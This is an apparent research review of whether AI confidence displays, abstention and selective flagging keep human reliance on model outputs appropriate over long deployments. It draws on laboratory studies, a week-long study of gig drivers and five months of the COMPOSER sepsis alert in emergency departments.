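# Can a model's uncertainty signals keep human reliance appropriate over months?

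## What is an uncertainty signal, and when is reliance on a model appropriate?

An uncertainty signal is anything a model shows or does that indicates to a person how likely its output is to be wrong. Models are often used to produce many outputs, such as scan readings, diagnoses, code or answers to questions, while a person checks them and is responsible for the result. Most of the outputs are right, but the person can't check them all equally well. A radiologist with sixty scans to get through before evening should focus on the ones the model is most likely to have got wrong, which the signal is meant to identify.

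Whether this works depends on the radiologist as much as on the model, because an accurate warning doesn't help the patient if the radiologist stopped reading warnings in the second month.

### Three kinds of signal

A confidence display is a number, range, colour or phrase beside the output. The one most people see daily is the "70% chance of rain" in a weather app. For chatbots, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, category labels and ordinary sentences, and *U-Lens* (2026) also lists graphical forms.

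A model abstains when it gives no prediction because its estimated reliability is too low. Dictation software abstains when it writes "inaudible" instead of guessing a word, as does a chatbot that answers "I don't know". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats hedged wording, abstention and numeric scores as three expressions of the same uncertainty. They affect users quite differently, since a user has to respond somehow to a missing answer but can overlook a hedge.

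Selective flagging marks some cases for closer human review and leaves the rest unflagged. For example, an expenses program might read receipts and highlight doubtful totals in yellow. Unflagged totals can still be wrong. The flags often come from just a confidence score and a cut-off, so they are only as stable as the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that differently worded but equivalent requests for a confidence score on the same answer could move the score enough to change decisions based on a cut-off.

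Many alarms are not uncertainty signals. A hospital program that warns a nurse of possible sepsis gives information about the patient, but not about how likely the program is to be wrong. People may well respond to alarms and uncertainty signals in the same way, but that analogy needs its own evidence.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that 80% of the outputs it marks with 80% confidence are right. A miscalibrated display can mislead even someone who pays close attention to it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify cities from photographs with an AI adviser that was right 70% of the time. For one group the displayed confidence averaged 80%, and only about a quarter of that group noticed the mismatch. Besides being calibrated, the scores have to separate doubtful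 cases from safe ones. A model that is right nine times in ten and shows "90%" beside every output is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Researchers largely agree on these definitions but measure reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten measured only whether the person's final decision followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Another ten used a newer pair of measures, and the remaining two used a scheme based on how far the technology dominates the person's judgement.

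The trouble with looking only at final decisions shows up when person and model agree. Suppose a doctor and a model both take a mole for harmless, and both are wrong. By final decisions this counts as over-reliance, although the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. If both are right it counts as appropriate reliance, although the doctor may have ignored the model entirely. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by asking for a decision before showing the advice, then allowing a revision, and then leaving out every case in which the first decision and the advice already matched. Only the disagreements count, and they yield two fractions:

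$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the model's answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept their own answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong}}$$

In each fraction, the numerator counts a subset of the cases in the denominator. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance. Neither number means much without the other. Someone who adopts every suggestion scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, someone who ignores the model scores the reverse, and someone who decides by coin toss scores 0.5 on each. The two scores add up to 1 in all three cases, and only a person who can tell good advice from bad gets a higher sum.

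Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who got advice without explanations switched in about 30% of the cases where the advice would have corrected them, and kept their own answer in about 72% of the cases where it would have misled them. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants accepted bad advice 28% of the time, almost as often as good advice, which suggests that they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) divides the rate at which people take helpful advice by the rate at which they take harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people do no better than chance at telling the two apart, and the hotel review results give about 1.05. A useful uncertainty signal should raise that ratio, and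 the question for this report is whether the increase lasts for months.

Calculating the two fractions requires a record of each person's first decision, made before they see the model's advice. A workstation that shows the model's finding as soon as the scan opens does not record what the radiologist would have concluded alone, so a hospital study will often have to use cruder outcomes, such as how often staff override the model or how many errors they miss. Asking for a first decision also changes behaviour. Bo and colleagues chose the two-step format partly because it makes online participants engage with the question before they see any advice. Ordinary work often has no such step, so participants in the experiments that measure reliance most cleanly may also pay more attention than people do on a normal working day.

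### A worked example

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. The system leaves 800 high-confidence cases unmarked, and these contain 32 errors. It flags the other 200, which contain 68. These flags are relatively good, because a fifth of the cases contains about two thirds of the errors. Their positive predictive value, the share of flags that mark a real error, is 34%, so a reviewer finds an error in about one of every three flagged cases.

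If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in flagged cases and none elsewhere, they correct about 48 errors and miss about 20. The 32 errors in unflagged cases also get through, for a total of 52. Now suppose the catch rate falls to 35%.

| | Cases | Model errors | Errors left at a 70% catch rate | Errors left at a 35% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 800 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Flagged | 200 | 68 | 20.4 | 44.2 |
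| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 52.4 | 76.2 |

The errors that get through have risen by almost half, but the model has not changed. It flags the same cases with the same positive predictive value, and a calibration check would give the same result both times. Because only the reviewers' attention has changed, a hospital that monitored just the model, however carefully, would not detect the increase.

The catch rate could fall over a long deployment while relative self-reliance stays the same. If careful reviewers reach the right answer by themselves on 80% of the flagged errors, and keep it against the model's advice in 87.5% of those cases, the catch rate is 70%. That rate would halve if they began to defer to the model and kept their correct answers only 44% of the time. It would also halve if they looked so briefly that they reached the right answer by themselves in only 40% of cases, but kept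 it as often as before. Relative self-reliance would fall in the first case but not in the second, because it counts only cases where the person's first answer was correct.

### Two ways for attention to fail

In the example, people respond less to flags, but they can also stop looking at unflagged cases. The table leaves out this possibility because it assumes that reviewers catch no errors in those cases to begin with. If reviewers instead skim the unflagged cases and catch a quarter of the errors there, 8 of the 32, then 44 errors remain at the 70% catch rate. If they come to treat the absence of a flag as clearance, they miss those 8 as well, and the total rises to 52.

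Flagging is meant to cause some of this shift in attention. In this example, one in 25 unflagged cases hides an error, so a minute spent on one is much less useful than a minute spent on a flagged case, and it is sensible for reviewers to divide their time accordingly. The shift becomes a failure when the unflagged errors are the dangerous ones, or when the model gets worse on unflagged cases and nobody checks them closely enough to notice.

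*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the warning appears, and reliance is not taking precautions when it doesn't. Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than the word in "appropriate reliance", which covers both responses. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

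*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found a messier pattern than this. Its 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also watching a gauge, which for most of them had an automated alarm. An alarm that missed failures seemed to affect only what students did while it was silent. An alarm prone to false alarms weakened their response to alarms and also affected the silent periods, when they steered worse than students with a perfect alarm. This suggests that they were checking the gauge for themselves. More than half of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone system were genuine, compared with 34% in the worked example.

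Poor flags can reduce people's attention to flagged cases and increase their attention to unflagged ones. These effects could largely cancel out in a measure of overall vigilance or total errors caught, so studies have to measure flagged and unflagged cases separately.

### Why months matter

The gauge experiment ran for 100 trials of 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes, which is fairly long for this field. The median participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished in under ten minutes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that the typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials and no feedback about which answers had been correct. At the flagging rate of the worked example, 30 trials would contain six flags, two of them marking real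 errors. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would pass 30 cases on the first afternoon and see about 200 flags in the first month.

An hour-long session gives any effects of those two hundred flags little time to appear. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal, caused by repeated exposure. Alert fatigue is the broader term for any declining response to alerts, whether from habituation, workload or too many uninformative alerts. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) expects that prompts to think again may lose their effect in this way. de Jong adds a cause that no laboratory reproduces, which is that the aids that reduce over-reliance tend to take effort, and a workplace that counts cases per day leaves little time for it. Bo and colleagues also worry that the fixed disclaimer they tested may lose its effect. *SPHERE* (2025)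 notes that novelty can also bias short evaluations of a new technology.

Reliance could also become more appropriate over time. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI as long as they had informative signals to learn from. A reviewer who saw a thousand cases with known outcomes might learn how well a flag predicts an error. But while reviewers can find errors in the flagged cases they check, they may never learn of errors in unflagged cases, because nobody reopens them.

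An effect on reviewers' behaviour is durable if it stays the same size over weeks and months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) makes this precise by defining the total effect of having the system, compared with not having it, as the sum of an immediate effect and a habituation effect. The immediate effect is the effect of assistance on someone receiving it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference, at a given time, between someone who has had assistance all along and someone who is just starting to receive it. It can be positive or negative because it includes both learning and the effect wearing off.

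In the worked example, suppose that reviewers without flags spread their attention evenly, catching 30 of the 100 errors and missing 70. On the first day with flags they miss 52, an immediate gain of 18. Some months later their catch rate on flagged errors has halved and they miss 76, a habituation loss of 24. The hospital now misses six more errors than if it had never installed the flags, but an experiment that ended after an hour would have measured the gain of 18. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that 51 addressed the possibility that behaviour changes with exposure.

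## Do confidence displays improve reliance, and does the effect survive repeated use?

Confidence displays change what people do within minutes. A high score makes people more likely to accept an answer, and a low score makes them hesitate. Reliance improves only if right answers get high scores and wrong answers get low ones, and even then people often do no better than they would without the scores. There is much less evidence about what happens after the first session. The longest study found for this report followed 51 drivers through up to seven days of use, and it measured how much they trusted a tool, not whether they could tell its good advice from its bad.

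### What a score changes in one session

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Each person answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study solved only about 26% alone. The confidence label was accurate on eight puzzles (high on right advice or low on wrong advice), misleading on seven, and "medium" on the other five.

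Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the label pointed the right way, and by 2 points when it pointed the wrong way. Appropriate reliance was 0.47 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. This measure also counts people becoming more confident in a right answer they share with the AI, or less confident in a wrong one.

Participants followed the confidence labels even though the labels pointed the right way only eight times out of fifteen, barely better than a coin toss. Anyone who knew this would have ignored them. When correct advice carried a low-confidence label, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it, and the odds of rejecting the correction were about six times the odds of accepting it. With a high-confidence label, the odds of rejecting it were about half the odds of accepting it.

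Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. Nobody saw the advice without a label, so the experiment shows how much worse a misleading label is than a truthful one, but not whether a truthful label is better than no label.

Li and colleagues tested a subtler error in their city-photo task. The AI's average confidence score was accurate for one group, ten points too high for another and ten points too low for a third. With accurate scores, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain was 7.2 points with overconfident scores, because people took more wrong advice, and 6.5 points with underconfident scores, because they rejected more correct advice. Either error reduced the benefit by roughly two fifths.

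In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave participants the right answer after each of ten practice photos and showed them a summary of the AI's accuracy. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, up from just over a quarter.

Their decisions hardly improved. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice (the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%) but rejected more right advice (the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%). Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. For people with the underconfident AI, none of these measures changed significantly. People discounted the whole overconfident system, including the accuracy of its predictions, which had not changed, when the sensible response was to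 subtract ten points from each confidence score. A hospital that discovers its model is overconfident may therefore not be able to fix the problem just by telling staff.

Verbal hedges can have similar effects to numerical confidence displays. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answers without hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9%) and was more accurate (72.8% vs. 63.9%). Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who worked without the AI got 74.2% right, so the hedges prevented most of the loss in accuracy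 from using the AI.

Accuracy went up even though the hedges were assigned to answers at random and so contained no information about which answers were wrong. This is probably because participants could look things up. Those who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, and a search can expose a wrong answer whether or not the hedge was warranted.

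Accuracy in this group was also almost as high on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Both figures are well above the 63.9% accuracy of people who saw no hedges, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models. This suggests that the hedges worked largely as a general warning about the system. Such a warning helps when the system is wrong half the time, but it doesn't show people which answers to doubt. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which could matter over months.

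Clinicians respond to low confidence scores too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 health professionals, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with a real model that was right 81% of the time. When the model showed confidence below 90%, they trusted its suggestions less, agreed with them less and took about 50% longer than when it showed no score.

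The effect on their accuracy is unclear. The discussion reports a small but significant fall of 1.5 percentage points under high confidence and attributes it to over-reliance. The results table also shows a fall of 8.7 points under low confidence, but lists it as far from significant. Both estimates come from the same 28 clinicians, so the two significance values may well have been swapped. If so, the significant fall was on the low-confidence images. That would not show that low scores harm clinicians, because images that make a model unsure are often hard for people too, and harder images would also explain the extra time. The clinicians always saw the suggestions without scores first, so the effect of the scores can't be separated from the effect of practice.

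Few of these experiments compare a confidence display with a bare prediction, which is the choice a designer faces. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared them on two kinds of problem, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on six problems out of ten. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities for every possible answer scored 60.5%, the highest of any group but not significantly higher than people who saw only the AI's answer. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% with only the answer. Groups of 20 could easily miss a moderate benefit, but these results show no sign of a large one.

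The probabilities on the visual puzzles did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the responses they had collected. It took the AI's answer when its top probability was well above the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule scored 69.5%, nine points more than people had scored when they saw the same probabilities. Because the researchers devised the rule after the fact, this figure may overstate its accuracy somewhat, but the participants still left a good part of the information unused.

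People may gain little from a confidence score even when they interpret it correctly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which a confidence display failed to improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. For example, a radiologist who sees a score of 55% for a blurred scan knows that the AI's reading is doubtful, but still has to make a diagnosis from the same blurred scan.

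### Learning from outcomes

Over weeks of use, people at least sometimes find out which answers were right, and this experience can outweigh the confidence display. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

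People can also learn from experience to interpret misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how confident an AI was, guessed whether its answer was right, and found out immediately. Over repeated trials, they got better at this when the scores were too high, too low, or even reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. This is more encouraging than the result from Li and colleagues, whose participants had feedback on at most ten practice photos and none during the main task. But the situation was much easier than ordinary work, because participants had only the score to attend to and always learned within seconds whether the AI was right, while a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour.

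Repeated exposure can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's displayed confidence while they worked together, and that this alignment persisted when they went back to working alone. Immediate feedback reduced the alignment. A reviewer whose confidence has come to follow the display will feel most certain when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

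### After a run of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens after a confidence display has been badly wrong. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence score. The questions had invented premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely almost entirely on the score. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then saw the outcome.

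In normal operation the AI was right 70% of the time. It showed confidence scores of 45% to 85% on right answers and 20% to 55% on wrong ones. An answer marked 60% was therefore always right, which made the scores easier to use than calibrated ones, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. A participant who accepted every answer marked above about 50% would seldom lose a bet.

The control group saw 60 questions of this kind. A second group saw ten, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal questions. The five wrong answers broke the rule participants had just learned.

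The second group bet about 5 cents per question and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. After the errors, the second group earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. In place of the errors, a third group saw five correct answers with very low confidence scores. This group's bets fell much less, but its earnings still dropped to 4.2 cents per question.

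A follow-up varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
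| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single bad answer did not produce a statistically significant drop in bets, but after five or more, bets were at least a cent lower for the rest of the session. In the last third of the session, people who had seen five bad answers judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92%, yet they still bet 1.5 cents less than that group. They had relearned how to read the score but were reluctant to stake money on it. A study would have to measure both trust and decisions to detect that trust stayed low after decisions had nearly recovered.

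Confident errors on one type of question also lowered bets on another. When the session mixed trivia with mathematics and the confident errors occurred in only one of the two, bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected type and by 0.5 cents on the other. If this carries over to medicine, users could trust a model somewhat less on knee scans after it makes confident errors on chest scans.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe these effects as long-term, but the average session lasted 6.7 minutes, and the 45 questions after the errors would have taken about five minutes. The five bad answers also made up a third of all the answers participants had seen by then. Five errors after a thousand good answers might matter much less. Dhuliawala and colleagues also suggest that the gaps between uses in ordinary life could soften the reaction.

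### When trust moves and the display does not

Reliance can drift without a dramatic failure. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people work through 30 problems with an AI that always displayed its confidence. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of laypeople answered school science questions, one with calibrated scores and one with overconfident scores. A third group, made up of 20 doctors, used calibrated scores to diagnose synthetic patients from lists of symptoms.

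The doctors' reliance depended heavily on their current trust, not on the AI's confidence score alone, so a diagnosis marked 60% could influence them differently depending on what had happened earlier in the session. In cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. In all three groups, people's trust at the start of a problem correlated strongly with how often they switched to the AI's answer, with coefficients between 0.80 and 0.95.

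These figures pool cases from different people, and a doctor who trusts AI in general contributes more of the high-trust cases, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between doctors rather than changes within one doctor over the session. The numbers are also small, since the AI made only about 170 wrong diagnoses across all 20 doctors, before any division by trust. Still, a display can stay calibrated while the people who read it become more credulous or more dismissive, which matters for long deployments.

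Srinivasan and Thomason also tried adding reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these only at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%. Showing them on every problem helped less, and with the overconfident AI, people at high trust did worse than with no added reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine such text less closely when it is always there. That would be a kind of habituation within 30 problems, but the experiment did not measure how closely people read.

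### A week with gig drivers

Chen and Sadeh (2025), in *Missing Pieces*, studied a confidence display outside the laboratory. Their participants drove for services such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, where pay varies from hour to hour and is hard for drivers to predict. A web tool estimated what a driver could earn in each hour of the week and recommended a schedule. Unlike most study participants in this field, the drivers knew the work well and had real income at stake.

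The estimates were averages of what drivers on the same services in the same city had earned in each time slot a month earlier. The uncertainty therefore came mostly from how many customers would want a ride, not from a model that assigned lower confidence to some predictions than to others. A range around such an estimate is still a confidence display, but it is only loosely related to the confidence score shown beside a diagnosis.

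Chen and Sadeh randomly assigned 51 drivers to four designs. The hedged design kept the ranges but stated what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average instead of what "you will earn".

| Design | What drivers saw | Started | Finished all seven days | Average trust before use (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Average earnings by hour and week | 13 | 6 | 3.34 |
| Daily | Average earnings by hour and day | 14 | 10 | 3.63 |
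| Ranges | Average, pessimistic and optimistic earnings | 12 | 7 | 4.18 |
| Ranges with hedge | The same ranges, with hedged wording | 12 | 11 | 3.37 |

Drivers rated their trust once, after seeing the schedule but before using it. They then used the tool on seven days, which they could spread over two weeks. On each of these days, they received the recommended schedule by email shortly before their working hours, and afterwards a second email with questions about their trust, the accuracy of the estimate and their plans for the next day. They did not have to follow the schedule.

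Ranges raised initial trust by 0.85 points over the base design, and the hedged wording removed almost all of that gain. Both differences were statistically significant. One driver in the hedged group still struggled with the idea that the estimates drew on drivers with different habits from his, so the wording had apparently not made the source of the uncertainty clear to him. Chen and Sadeh suggest that ranges helped because drivers could use them directly to plan a day, while a sentence about other drivers did not help them work out their own earnings.

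The results over time are weaker. Trust rose by 0.10 points a day more in the range group than in the base group, and the reliance score by 0.14 more. Neither difference was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.06). Chen and Sadeh conclude that ranges led drivers to maintain their trust and reliance. That may be true, but only seven drivers in the range group and six in the base group finished the week, so a few individuals could have produced these trends or hidden larger ones.

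A less expected change was that inaccurate estimates seem to have mattered less to drivers' trust as the week went on. Each evening drivers reported whether their earnings had come out about the same as the estimate. In the study's statistical model, a match on the first day went with trust about 0.3 points higher than a mismatch. This difference shrank by 0.12 points a day and was gone by the fourth day. It shrank because trust rose by 0.13 points a day on days when the estimate did not match, but by only 0.01 points a day on days when it did.

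This could mean that drivers stopped holding errors against the tool, which would weaken the hope that users will keep noticing errors. Two other explanations are at least as plausible. Drivers who minded the misses may have left the study, so those who remained were more forgiving. Drivers also reported a mismatch when they earned more than the estimate, so not every mismatch was a disappointment. One man in the range group said that he always beat the average and had begun to treat it as his low figure. He had corrected the display from experience, much as the participants in *Learning to Trust* did, and had no reason to trust it less.

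The reliance score is also flawed because it counts dropping out of the study as relying less on the tool. Drivers scored 1 if they planned to rely on the tool more the next day, 0 if about the same, and −1 if they planned to rely on it less or did not complete the next day's tasks. But people leave studies for many reasons, and half of the $40 payment was a bonus for finishing, which gave drivers a reason to stay whatever they thought of the schedule.

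Dropout is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion about wording. The hedged group, where trust had supposedly suffered, kept 11 of its 12 drivers, while the range group kept 7 of 12. Reliance scores differed significantly between any two groups only on the sixth day, when the range group averaged 0.71 and the hedged group −0.18. With seven and eleven drivers, these averages correspond to totals of +5 and −2, so the gap would have been considerably smaller if two or three drivers had had different plans for the next day.

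Across all designs, trust rose during the week while the reliance score fell, and the two were only weakly related. Some drivers reported high reliance but low trust. This is a good reason not to treat rising trust in a survey as evidence about behaviour.

The larger gap is that Chen and Sadeh measured trust and intended reliance, but not whether drivers relied less on the tool when it was wrong. A test of appropriate reliance would need a record of the hours each driver worked and a way to judge which recommendations had been bad. Researchers could then check, for example, whether drivers were less likely to work recommended hours with wide ranges. In interviews with seven of the drivers, four described the tool as a reference point for routines they already had, and three had adopted its estimates as earnings goals. A driver who treats an uncertain estimate as a goal may trust the tool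 a great deal and pay little attention to the uncertainty.

### Beyond the first week

A limited search of preprints found no study that followed a confidence display for longer than these seven days of use, though journals in medicine or aviation may contain one. Chen and Sadeh called theirs the first real-world study of how displays of uncertainty affect trust over time, and said such studies are scarce because they are hard to run in practice.

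Part of the difficulty is measurement. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that conclude researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. In a laboratory, researchers can score every decision because they know the right answers in advance. In a workplace, they may learn the right answers late or never, and surveys of trust are much easier to collect than scored decisions.

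Some studies have repeated the same questions over a longer period, but they don't cover how people respond to a model's confidence scores. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about their own ability to check solutions, including solutions from AI. For difficult problems, the share who felt confident that they could check the answer rose from 85.7% to 91.4% between the first and second waves, then fell to 68.1% in the third. People who feel less able to check an answer might become more careful, or they might give up checking. The length of the study still matters, because one that ended after the second wave would have reported a rise.

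## Does a model that withholds doubtful predictions keep its alerts heeded?

A confidence display leaves staff to discount doubtful predictions themselves. A model can instead withhold those predictions, so that staff see only the more reliable ones. If this removes enough false alarms, staff may keep taking the remaining alerts seriously.

Two emergency departments in San Diego have used COMPOSER, a program that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and withholds predictions it is unsure about. The nurses' responses to its alerts stayed steady over five months, but the average nurse received only about eight alerts in that time, too few to show much about habituation. The nurses also apparently could not tell when the model had abstained, so abstention could not direct their attention to the cases it was unsure about.

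### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

The COMPOSER algorithm estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Before each estimate, it checks how unusual the case is compared with past ones, using a statistical method called conformal prediction (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

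The model first condenses the patient's current record into a list of 40 numbers, $h$. It then compares this list with two reference sets of past examples, one septic and one non-septic. Shashikumar and colleagues chose these examples from the training data, leaving out records with too many missing measurements or badly wrong risk scores. For the new patient and for each of the $M$ examples in a set, the model calculates a nonconformity score:

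$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two lists have a similar pattern and falls towards −1 as they diverge. Because of the minus sign, a case that is unlike the others gets a high score. The next step is to find what share of the reference examples are at least as unusual as the new patient:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of reference examples with } \eta_i \geq \eta_{\text{new}}}{M}$$

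Suppose a set holds 1,000 examples. If 300 of them are at least as unusual as the new patient, $p$ is 0.30 and the patient is not unusual for that set. If only 20 are, $p$ is 0.02. COMPOSER calculates a risk score if $p$ is above 0.05 for either set. Otherwise, it labels that hour "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

This check catches unfamiliar patients and records with odd or missing data, but it misses some doubtful predictions. A patient who resembles both sets passes the check but may be among the hardest to classify.

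Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on past records from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital, covering more than 6 million hourly predictions. The model labelled roughly 20% of the hours from non-septic patients indeterminate, and 8% of those from septic patients. In emergency departments, it did so for 13.6–16.1% of hours from non-septic patients and 6.5–9.9% of hours from septic patients. When it withheld a prediction for a septic patient, it usually made one in some other hour. In the median test group, it labelled every septic hour indeterminate for only 1.1% of septic patients.

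### How many false alarms did abstention remove?

Shashikumar and colleagues say the indeterminate label reduced false alarms by 77–85% compared with baseline models. They also compared COMPOSER with the sepsis alert sold by Epic, which supplies San Diego's electronic records.

| Setting | Compared with | Its false alarms per 100 patient-hours | COMPOSER's | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory intensive care | Simpler neural network | 29.6 | 4.3 | 85% |
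| Emory emergency | Simpler neural network | 17.2 | 3.8 | 78% |
| San Diego intensive care | Epic's alert | 13.2 | 2.9 | 78% |
| San Diego emergency | Epic's alert | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% |

The last row matters most here because San Diego went on to use COMPOSER in its emergency departments. There it produced almost as many false alarms as Epic's commercial alert. But it missed fewer cases, judging by the results for patients without an alert, and it typically gave its warning an hour before doctors suspected infection, while Epic's came at about the time they suspected it.

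The larger reductions may not come from abstention alone, since COMPOSER also differs from the simpler network in other ways, such as giving less weight to old measurements. In Emory's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 13.4 fewer false alarms per 100 patient-hours than the simpler network and abstained in at most 16.1% of non-septic hours. Abstention could explain the whole difference only if more than four fifths of the hours in which COMPOSER abstained would otherwise have produced a false alarm. The positive predictive value, which is closer to what a nurse would notice, was 13.4% for COMPOSER and 13.0% for the simpler network. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in false alarms.

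### Five months in two emergency departments

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the two San Diego departments from 7 December 2022 to 30 April 2023. When a patient's risk score was above a threshold, a warning listing the main reasons for the score appeared as the nurse opened the patient's chart. The nurse could reply that they suspected no infection, that tests or treatment for sepsis were already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Each reply silenced the alert for that patient for 8 or 12 hours.

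There were about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases, and closed 5.9% of the alerts without a reply. Responses stayed consistent over the five months.

Five months is a long time for this field, but the average nurse received fewer alerts than a typical laboratory session has trials. At 1.65 alerts a month, a nurse would take ten years to receive the 200 or so flags that a reviewer with 50 cases a day might get in one month. The 5.9% of alerts that went unanswered amounts to only about 14 a month across both departments, so a modest rise would be hard to distinguish from chance.

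A reply also doesn't prove that the nurse paid attention. A nurse who clicks "no infection suspected" to close the window counts the same as one who has just examined the patient. Boussina and colleagues did find that replies were related to later treatment. After adjusting for age, severity of illness and other factors, they found that patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor than when the nurse gave no reply. But nurses may have made that promise mostly for patients who already looked ill. Antibiotics also came about 19 hours sooner when nurses replied that tests or treatment were already in progress, and the alert can hardly have caused care that began before the nurse answered it.

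### What the fall in deaths can show

During the five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 patients.

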